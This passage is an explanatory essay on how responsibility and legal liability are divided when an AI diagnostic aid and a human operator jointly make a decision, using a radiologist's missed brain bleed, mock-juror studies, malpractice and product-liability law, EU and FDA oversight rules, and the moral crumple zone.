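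If investigators have records of many similar decisions, they can use them to calculate the operator's average share with the original formula. For a single decision, Douer and Meyer propose two other measures. One compares three estimates of the probability of a signal: one from the aid's report alone, one from the operator's evidence alone, and one from an ideal combination of the two. If D is the distance between two estimates, then

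operator's share of the information = D(combined, aid alone) / [D(combined, aid alone) + D(combined, operator alone)]

The share is high when the combined estimate is close to the operator's and far from the aid's. (D is the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.) The other measure is how reasonable the chosen action was:

reasonableness = e^(expected value of the chosen action − expected value of the best action)

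The best action scores 1, or 100%, and worse ones score less.

In Douer and Meyer's example, the aid has a d′ of 2, the operator has a d′ of 1.5, and 20% of cases are signals. The aid reports a signal, which by itself implies a 72% probability that the case is a signal. But the operator's own observation implies a probability of only 1%, and combining the two gives 8%. The operator therefore provides about 79% of the information, despite being the less sensitive detector. With the example's payoffs, treating the case as noise is clearly the best choice, so that choice gets a reasonableness score of 100%.

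The operator does this, and the case is a signal. On these measures, the operator contributed most of the information behind the bad result but still acted entirely reasonably, because such a decision will go wrong 8% of the time. The original share doesn't separate how much the operator contributed from how reasonably the operator acted. The new information measure also improves on the original share when the operator and the aid have identical evidence, because it gives the operator half of the responsibility instead of none.

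Both measures use what an ideal operator would have concluded, because investigators can't observe what the real operator believed. The operator in the example may have overruled the aid out of habit, but the scores would be the same. Investigators also have to reconstruct what the operator saw, which may be difficult if the only record is a coloured light.

The reasonableness score is also weak because it depends on the units. When the dairy operator remembers a tank as full and goes to check, the expected cost of checking is about 737 shekels more than that of flushing. The score is e to the power of −737, or practically zero, if costs are in shekels, but e to the power of −0.737, or 48%, if they are in thousands of shekels. An investigator could therefore make the same check look absurd or fairly sensible by changing the units. Stating the expected loss directly, as 737 shekels, avoids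 the problem.

### When the operator gets tired

All these calculations treat the operator's ability as fixed. *Quantifying Levels of Influence and Causal Responsibility in Dynamic Decision Making Events* (Saad and Meyer, 2023) extends this work to decisions that unfold over time, using a measure of how strongly one thing causes another. In their model, an aid has a major influence only if it is highly sensitive and the operator isn't. A very sensitive operator is unlikely to abandon their original position, however good the aid is.

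Saad and Meyer also found that if fatigue lowers the operator's sensitivity, the aid's influence, and therefore the operator's responsibility, can change sharply. They call this the "Responsibility Cliff".

The original formula gives an idea of how steep the drop could be. When the aid and an ideal operator both have a d′ of 2, the operator's share is 52%. If tiredness halves the operator's d′ to 1, the share falls to 20%. If the operator's d′ halves again, to 0.5, the share is below 1%, and the operator should follow the aid almost every time.

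This assumes that tired operators know how tired they are and defer to the aid accordingly. An operator whose d′ has fallen from 2 to 0.5 but who keeps using the same cutoffs will continue to overrule the aid and will be wrong more often. Their measured share will stay high, so a supervisor who monitors only that figure won't notice the problem.

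## Who is held liable when an aided decision causes harm?

An operator who adds almost nothing to an aid's output can still be held liable for the harm that follows. Judges and juries decide whether someone owed the injured person a duty, failed in it, and thereby caused the harm, rather than calculating each party's causal share.

*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, an experiment by Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues, presents a case of missed diagnosis. A 50-year-old arrives at an emergency department with sudden neurological symptoms that suggest a stroke. Most strokes come from a clot, which the drug t-PA can dissolve. Others come from bleeding, which t-PA makes worse, so a radiologist first checks a CT scan for bleeding. An AI system flags the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist misses the bleeding. The patient receives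 t-PA and suffers irreversible brain damage as a result.

The patient could sue the radiologist for a careless reading, the hospital for how it staffed the department and installed the aid, or the maker for selling a defective product.

### Negligence and the standard of care

The claim against the radiologist would normally be for negligence. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, explain that patients in both the United States and Germany must prove a duty of care, a breach of it, and a causal link between the breach and the injury. Whether there was a breach depends on the *standard of care*, meaning what a reasonably careful radiologist would have done in the same circumstances. In the United States, jurors usually decide this after hearing experts hired by each side, while German judges rely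 heavily on an independent expert they appoint.

A wrong diagnosis is not a breach in itself, since careful radiologists also miss bleeds. The American judge Learned Hand proposed a general test in 1947, in a case about a barge that had broken loose. Under his test, leaving out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of that harm. This is essentially the rule for deciding when to check an aid's output.

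Suppose the aid flags 90% of scans with bleeding and 5% of those without, and the radiologist, working independently, has the same error rates. If the aid flags a scan and the radiologist clears it, the chance that it contains a bleed is 17% in a hospital where 10% of scans show bleeding, and 1.9% where 1% do. Suppose also that a second opinion would settle the question, but the delay would do a fiftieth as much harm as giving t-PA to a bleeding patient. The second opinion is then worthwhile if the chance of a bleed is above 2%. Skipping it would be careless at the first hospital and defensible at the second, even though both radiologists overruled a correct flag.

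Juries rarely see such figures, and medical custom often carries more weight than a calculation, though it isn't always decisive. In *T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held a tug owner liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though most tug companies did not supply them. A patient could make a similar argument against a hospital that had no bleed detector.

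### Four versions of the case

The claims change with what the aid reported and what the radiologist did about it.

| The aid was | What happened | Strongest claim | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right and overruled | It flagged a bleed, but the radiologist cleared the scan | Negligent reading | Overruling can be reasonable if flags are often false |
| Wrong and followed | It flagged a scan without a bleed, and doctors withheld t-PA from a patient with a clot | Negligent reading or a defective aid | t-PA might not have helped this patient |
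| Wrong and rightly overruled | It flagged a scan without a bleed, and the patient received t-PA | Usually none | The radiologist was right |
| Silent | It did not flag a bleed, and the radiologist missed it too | Negligent reading or a defective aid | Careful readers and sound aids miss some bleeds |

A radiologist who correctly overrules an aid's flag for bleeding may still end up in court. The clot-dissolving drug t-PA sometimes causes bleeding in patients who had none on the scan. An injured patient's lawyer could then find the flag in the file, because some institutions permanently store the AI's findings with the images, according to *Radiologist burnout*. The radiologist would have to persuade a jury that the flag was false.

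If the aid raised no flag, a patient suing its maker has to show that a flag would probably have changed the diagnosis. If the radiologist had dismissed most similar flags in the past, the maker could argue that another would have made no difference.

### How mock jurors treat a missed bleed

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an earlier experiment by Bernstein's team, in which more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors. Each read about a missed brain bleed and a missed abnormality in the chest. The cases had five versions, which varied whether the radiologist had used AI, whether the AI had found the abnormality, and whether participants learned its error rate. The published results for the brain bleed are below.

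| What participants read | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist had no AI | 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and participants learned how often its negative results were wrong | 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

Some of the extra blame for overruling a correct flag is reasonable. How much is reasonable depends on how often flags are false, and participants who were not given error rates could not judge this.

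Bernstein thinks that people tend to see AI as perfect, and that learning its error rates makes them more sympathetic to radiologists who contradict it. There may be another reason error rates helped when the AI had also missed the bleed. If its negative results are rarely wrong, a miss suggests that the bleed was unusually hard to see, which supports the radiologist's defence.

The team's later experiment tested whether the order of reading matters. All 282 participants read about the patient who received t-PA after the radiologist overruled a correct flag. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, the radiologist read it without the AI and then again with it. Of the participants given the single-reading version, 75% (106 of 142) thought the radiologist had failed in their duty of care, compared with 53% (74 of 140) of those given the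 two-reading version.

Participants therefore gave credit for a more careful procedure, even though it led to the same wrong answer. This is consistent with negligence law, which judges conduct rather than results. According to AJMC (2026), nobody knows whether a second reading also protects a radiologist when the AI misses the abnormality. A second reading might not benefit patients, since the veterinary radiologists who gave an answer before seeing an aid's output agreed with it less often, even when the aid was right.

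These verdicts also give radiologists a personal reason to follow the aid. Suppose a radiologist weighed a miss only by the chance of losing a lawsuit over it, using the percentages from the first experiment. By the rule for the best cutoff, β would be about a quarter lower after a flag, and about an eighth higher when the aid flagged nothing, than it would be with the legal risk of working without AI. These changes would add to those that the aid's accuracy justifies. This pressure might improve decisions if the aid is good and operators underuse it, but with a poor aid it would lead to unnecessary tests and withheld treatment. Grayson Baird, one of Bernstein's co-authors, says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that patients then bear the anxiety and discomfort of follow-up tests, and everyone bears the cost.

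### Does it help to have followed the advice?

In an earlier experiment, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, 2021) tested the effect of following an AI's recommendation as well as rejecting it. About 2,000 US adults, a representative sample, each read one of four stories about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug (900 mg every three weeks) or a nonstandard one (4,500 mg), and the physician accepted or rejected the advice. The patient was harmed in every story. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision, so a higher rating implies less risk of liability.

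Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the study in 2023–24 with 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. German courts rely on physicians as experts.

| What the physician did | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted advice to give the standard dose | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Rejected advice to give the standard dose | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
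| Accepted advice to give the nonstandard dose | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Rejected advice to give the nonstandard dose | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

(The paper prints 60.07 for one of the physicians' ratings. On a seven-point scale this must be a misprint, and the other published figures imply 6.07.)

A physician who was advised to give the standard dose but gave a nonstandard one went against both the AI and medical custom. Comparing physicians who gave the same dose with and without the AI's support separates the two effects. In 2020, that support raised the rating by 1.22 points for either dose, while giving the standard dose instead of the nonstandard one raised it by only 0.68. Participants judged a physician who followed advice to give the nonstandard dose slightly less harshly than one who rejected that advice and gave the standard dose, although legal scholars had feared that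 following unorthodox advice would bring more liability for departing from custom.

The effect was much smaller in the later US sample, where the AI's support added 0.42 points and custom added 0.29. Among German adults, support for the nonstandard dose added only 0.07. German physicians were the most lenient group. Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that both the AI's advice and custom influenced these physicians. However, whether the dose was standard made no statistically significant difference to their ratings, though with only 248 physicians, the study could have missed a modest effect.

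These studies concern a recommended treatment, and people may judge a missed diagnosis differently. Participants also heard no expert witnesses and did not discuss the case with other jurors. In the first study, about a third of participants failed the comprehension checks, but including them did not change the main results.

Tobia and colleagues also point out that a physician's legal risk depends on how likely the patient is to come to harm in the first place:

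risk of liability = probability of harm × probability of liability if harm occurs

If rejecting bad advice cuts the chance of harm from 20% to 5% but raises the chance of liability after harm from 40% to 80%, the overall risk of liability falls from 8% to 4%. A physician with strong evidence that the aid is wrong therefore has both a legal and a medical reason to reject its advice.

### Claims against the hospital

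Under *vicarious liability*, an employer generally has to pay for harm that its employees negligently cause at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. This liability is less certain when a radiologist is an independent contractor, as is common in the United States.

A hospital can also be liable for its own negligence. In *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* (1965), the Illinois Supreme Court upheld a verdict against a hospital where a young man with a broken leg developed gangrene under his cast. The court said the jury could have found that the hospital had too few trained nurses to recognise his condition. A patient could similarly argue that a hospital had bought an unsuitable aid, failed to train its radiologists, or left them too little time to check its output.

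Installing an AI may also make patients more willing to blame the hospital. In *Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI* (2026), Choi, Kim and colleagues found that people held hospitals more responsible, and were more likely to consider legal action, when an AI was involved in the harm than when only a physician was. The difference was smaller if the physician had worked interactively with the AI. These findings concern reactions to the hospital, so they don't show whether people would blame the physician less.

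### Claims against the maker

Product liability law covers harm caused by defective products, which in the United States include those with a manufacturing fault, an unsafe design or inadequate warnings. Missing one bleed doesn't prove any of these, since a detector that finds 90% of bleeds will miss 10% even when it works as intended. The patient might have a better claim if the software performed far worse on the hospital's type of scanner than the maker had stated.

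A lower cutoff might have caught the bleed, and the patient's lawyer could call it a safer design. But it would also have flagged more patients with clots and delayed their treatment. The jury sees the patient whose bleed was missed, but not the patients a lower cutoff would have harmed.

US makers of drugs and medical devices can use the *learned intermediary* defence against claims that they failed to warn patients. They normally meet their duty to warn by informing the doctor, who can judge what the warning means for each patient. The defence fails if the warning to the doctor was inadequate, and it does not apply to claims of unsafe design. A maker could warn radiologists to read every scan as if the aid had found nothing. This would help its defence, but it would not stop people from giving weight to the aid's output, which they do in almost every experiment.

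US makers may also argue that federal approval blocks the claim. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that approval through the most demanding federal review rules out most state-law claims about a device's safety. It had allowed such claims in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), where the device had reached the market through a shorter review that mainly checks whether a device is equivalent to an existing one. Most AI products for radiology use the shorter review, so their makers usually lack this protection.

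European law is about to become more favourable to patients. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly includes software. A patient has to prove a defect, harm and a causal link, but not that the maker was careless. If the claim is plausible, a court can order the maker to disclose evidence, and it will presume a defect if the maker refuses. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that the defect or link is likely.

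The directive also requires the maker to compensate the patient in full when a defect and someone else's mistake both contributed to the harm, although the maker may be able to recover part of that compensation from the radiologist or hospital under national law. National law still governs claims that a radiologist or hospital was careless. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

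### What courts have decided so far

Public rulings offer limited guidance on how to divide liability for a diagnosis made with AI. Penn State explains that most malpractice cases settle privately and that the rest can take years. *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology* reported in 2020 that courts in the UK and Ireland had seemed reluctant to hold software developers liable.

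In *Research on intellectual property rights and legal liability definition*, Yang and Yang (2026) examined 17 disputes over children's diagnoses at one Chinese hospital. They attributed seven mainly to faults in the algorithm and seven to hospital negligence. In 11 cases, they judged that the division of liability did not match each party's contribution to the harm. The study is weak because it combines court rulings with mediation and internal files, and uses a scoring system that nobody has validated elsewhere. It also reports that 55.2% of cases took too long, which is not possible with 17 cases.

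After two aircraft collided near Überlingen while one controller was handling two workstations, a Swiss court tried eight employees of the air traffic control company Skyguide. In 2007, it convicted four of them of negligent homicide, giving three managers suspended prison sentences and the fourth employee a fine. The court held them criminally responsible for working conditions they had allowed, even though the controller and the crew of one of the aircraft, a Tupolev, had made the immediate errors.

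### Rules on human oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

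An amending law has postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those that score loan applicants, and until 2 August 2028 for systems in products covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). Once the duties apply, they could also help injured patients, because the Product Liability Directive presumes a defect when a product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm the patient suffered. Until then, a patient would have to rely on other rules, such as those for medical devices.

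Nominal human oversight may not be enough to make a person the decision-maker in law. The EU Court of Justice considered this in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a bank a low score for a woman who was then refused a loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied the score and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the applicant could be left without an explanation, because the bank would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA would not have to tell her.

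EU data-protection law generally prohibits significant decisions based solely on automated processing. There are exceptions, such as when the person consents, but that person can then usually demand human intervention and contest the result. The judgment concerned credit scores and did not decide who pays for a wrong diagnosis. But its reasoning could matter to makers of other aids whose users nearly always follow the output.

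Under US law, whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device depends partly on whether clinicians can check it. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains which programs a 2016 law exempts. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, lists the law's four conditions for exemption. The software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work with medical information, such as patient records or clinical guidelines, and support a health professional's decisions. The professional must also be able to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so as not to rely primarily on them.

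The bleed detector fails the first condition because it analyses an image, so the FDA regulates it even if it explains its results well. A program that suggests diagnoses from a patient's notes and cites the guidelines behind them could qualify for the exemption. Cooley describes the guidance issued on 6 January 2026, which also allows exempt software to give a single recommendation instead of several. The FDA replaced that version on 29 January, but the four conditions remain the same because they come from the statute.

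Cooley calls the FDA's concern about automation bias controversial because doctors often make urgent decisions and the guidance cites only one article, from 2004, to support the concern. The complaint about the citation is fair, but later experiments with radiologists and other doctors support the concern much better. A bigger weakness is that the exemption depends on whether a professional can review the basis for a recommendation, but the hospital decides whether they have time to do so. The guidance is also nonbinding and does not determine who is liable for harm.

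### The moral crumple zone

The term "moral crumple zone" comes from the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argued that when a complex system fails, blame tends to fall on the nearest human, even one who had little control over it. This protects the technology and the organisation behind it while harming the operator.

One of her main examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape for more than two hours. A light on the control panel went out, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed. It meant only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators then reduced the flow of emergency cooling water. A presidential commission agreed that the operators' mistakes had made the accident worse, but traced those mistakes to poor training,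 confusing procedures and a badly designed control room.

A 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, also fits the pattern. A self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian while the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking away from the road. US accident investigators found that her inattention was the probable cause, and that Uber had contributed by overseeing its drivers poorly and failing to guard against complacency. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The car was driving itself, so it was not a diagnostic aid, and Vasquez could have watched the road. But people are bad at watching for rare failures, and Uber had designed her job around that task.

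The juror experiments support Elish's claim only in part. Participants sided with the patient slightly less often when the AI had also missed the bleed than when there was no AI, so they were not harsher on a radiologist just for using one. They also tended to be lenient towards physicians who had followed bad advice. They blamed radiologists more when the AI had been right. But participants judged only the radiologist or physician, so these experiments can't show whether they would have preferred to blame the maker or the hospital.

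Professionals often expect to take the blame themselves. In a European Society of Radiology survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% of respondents expected the radiologist to bear legal responsibility for harm involving AI, and 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer. A psychiatrist interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* thought a doctor who simply trusted the machine would still be at fault if the patient died by suicide.

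### Does accepting the role mean accepting the blame?

One could reply to Elish that professionals choose their roles and get authority, pay and status in return. The patient can't inspect the software and relies on the radiologist to do so. Spreading responsibility among several parties could also make each less careful. *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (2026) calls this risk *responsibility diffusion*, in which clinicians feel less accountable and check an aid's output less critically.

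This is a good argument for holding radiologists to their duties, but those duties are to take reasonable care, not to guarantee a correct diagnosis. Radiologists who accept the job have not agreed to answer for a cutoff they can't see or a workload they can't refuse, though they do have a duty to speak up if they know that conditions make a proper check impossible. Everyone else involved also takes on duties by accepting a role. A maker that sells software for emergency departments must test it under realistic conditions, and a hospital that installs it must make checking possible.

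*Exploration and practice of AI-enabled smart caregiver-free ward with traditional Chinese medicine* describes how a hospital in Shenzhen, China, divided responsibility in writing. Developers are liable for proven design flaws, insufficient training data, and known errors they fail to correct. The hospital is responsible for deployment, training and audit logs. Clinicians remain responsible for the final decision and are liable if they skip the required verification or override a correct recommendation.

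The rule about skipped verification is reasonable because clinicians know whether they have followed the procedure. But they can't know at the time whether a recommendation is correct, so the rule about overriding a correct one is unreasonable. As written, it makes them liable even when overruling the aid was the best decision on the evidence they had. They could protect themselves by always following the aid, but then there would be no point in having them make the final decision.

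### Who should answer for cutoffs, staffing and training?

The hospital in Shenzhen takes responsibility for training but does not say who chooses the cutoff. Suppose a hospital's radiologists complain about false alarms, and managers raise the bleed detector's cutoff to halve the number of flags. A week later, a bleed scores just below the new cutoff, so the aid does not flag it, and the radiologist misses it. The radiologist should answer for how well they read the scan, but only the managers could have prevented the missed flag. The managers should have to show that the change was reasonable for patients as a whole, for example because radiologists had been ignoring flags. If the aid's maker had set the cutoff, the maker should have to justify that choice instead.

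Bellenguez and colleagues argue that as decision tools become more effective, part of the responsibility shifts from the person who decides to the analyst who builds the tool. They also point out that the client who orders a tool may not be the person who uses it. A hospital director might ask for software that gets through scans faster, and the developer might deliver it without either of them discussing that goal with the radiologists who will use it.

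Responsibility for staffing is easier to assign. If a hospital expects an aid to let each radiologist read twice as many scans, its managers have decided how much time is left for checking. The *Darling* and Skyguide cases suggest that courts can hold organisations or their managers responsible for such decisions. But if a radiologist had enough time to check and spent it on something else, the radiologist is at fault.

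A maker should have to tell users how often the aid is wrong, and on which kinds of patients and scanners. The hospital should then teach radiologists how likely disease is when the aid raises an alarm and when it doesn't, given how common the disease is among the hospital's own patients. But training about automation bias did not reduce flight crews' errors of omission, so a hospital can't rely on a course to make up for a workload that leaves radiologists no time to look at the scans.

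Assigning these responsibilities correctly in a dispute depends on records of what the aid displayed, which cutoff and software version were in use, and whether the radiologist read the scan before or after seeing the result. The AI Act will require organisations to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Patients often have years to bring a malpractice claim, so a hospital that deletes its logs after six months may be unable to show whether the aid flagged the scan.
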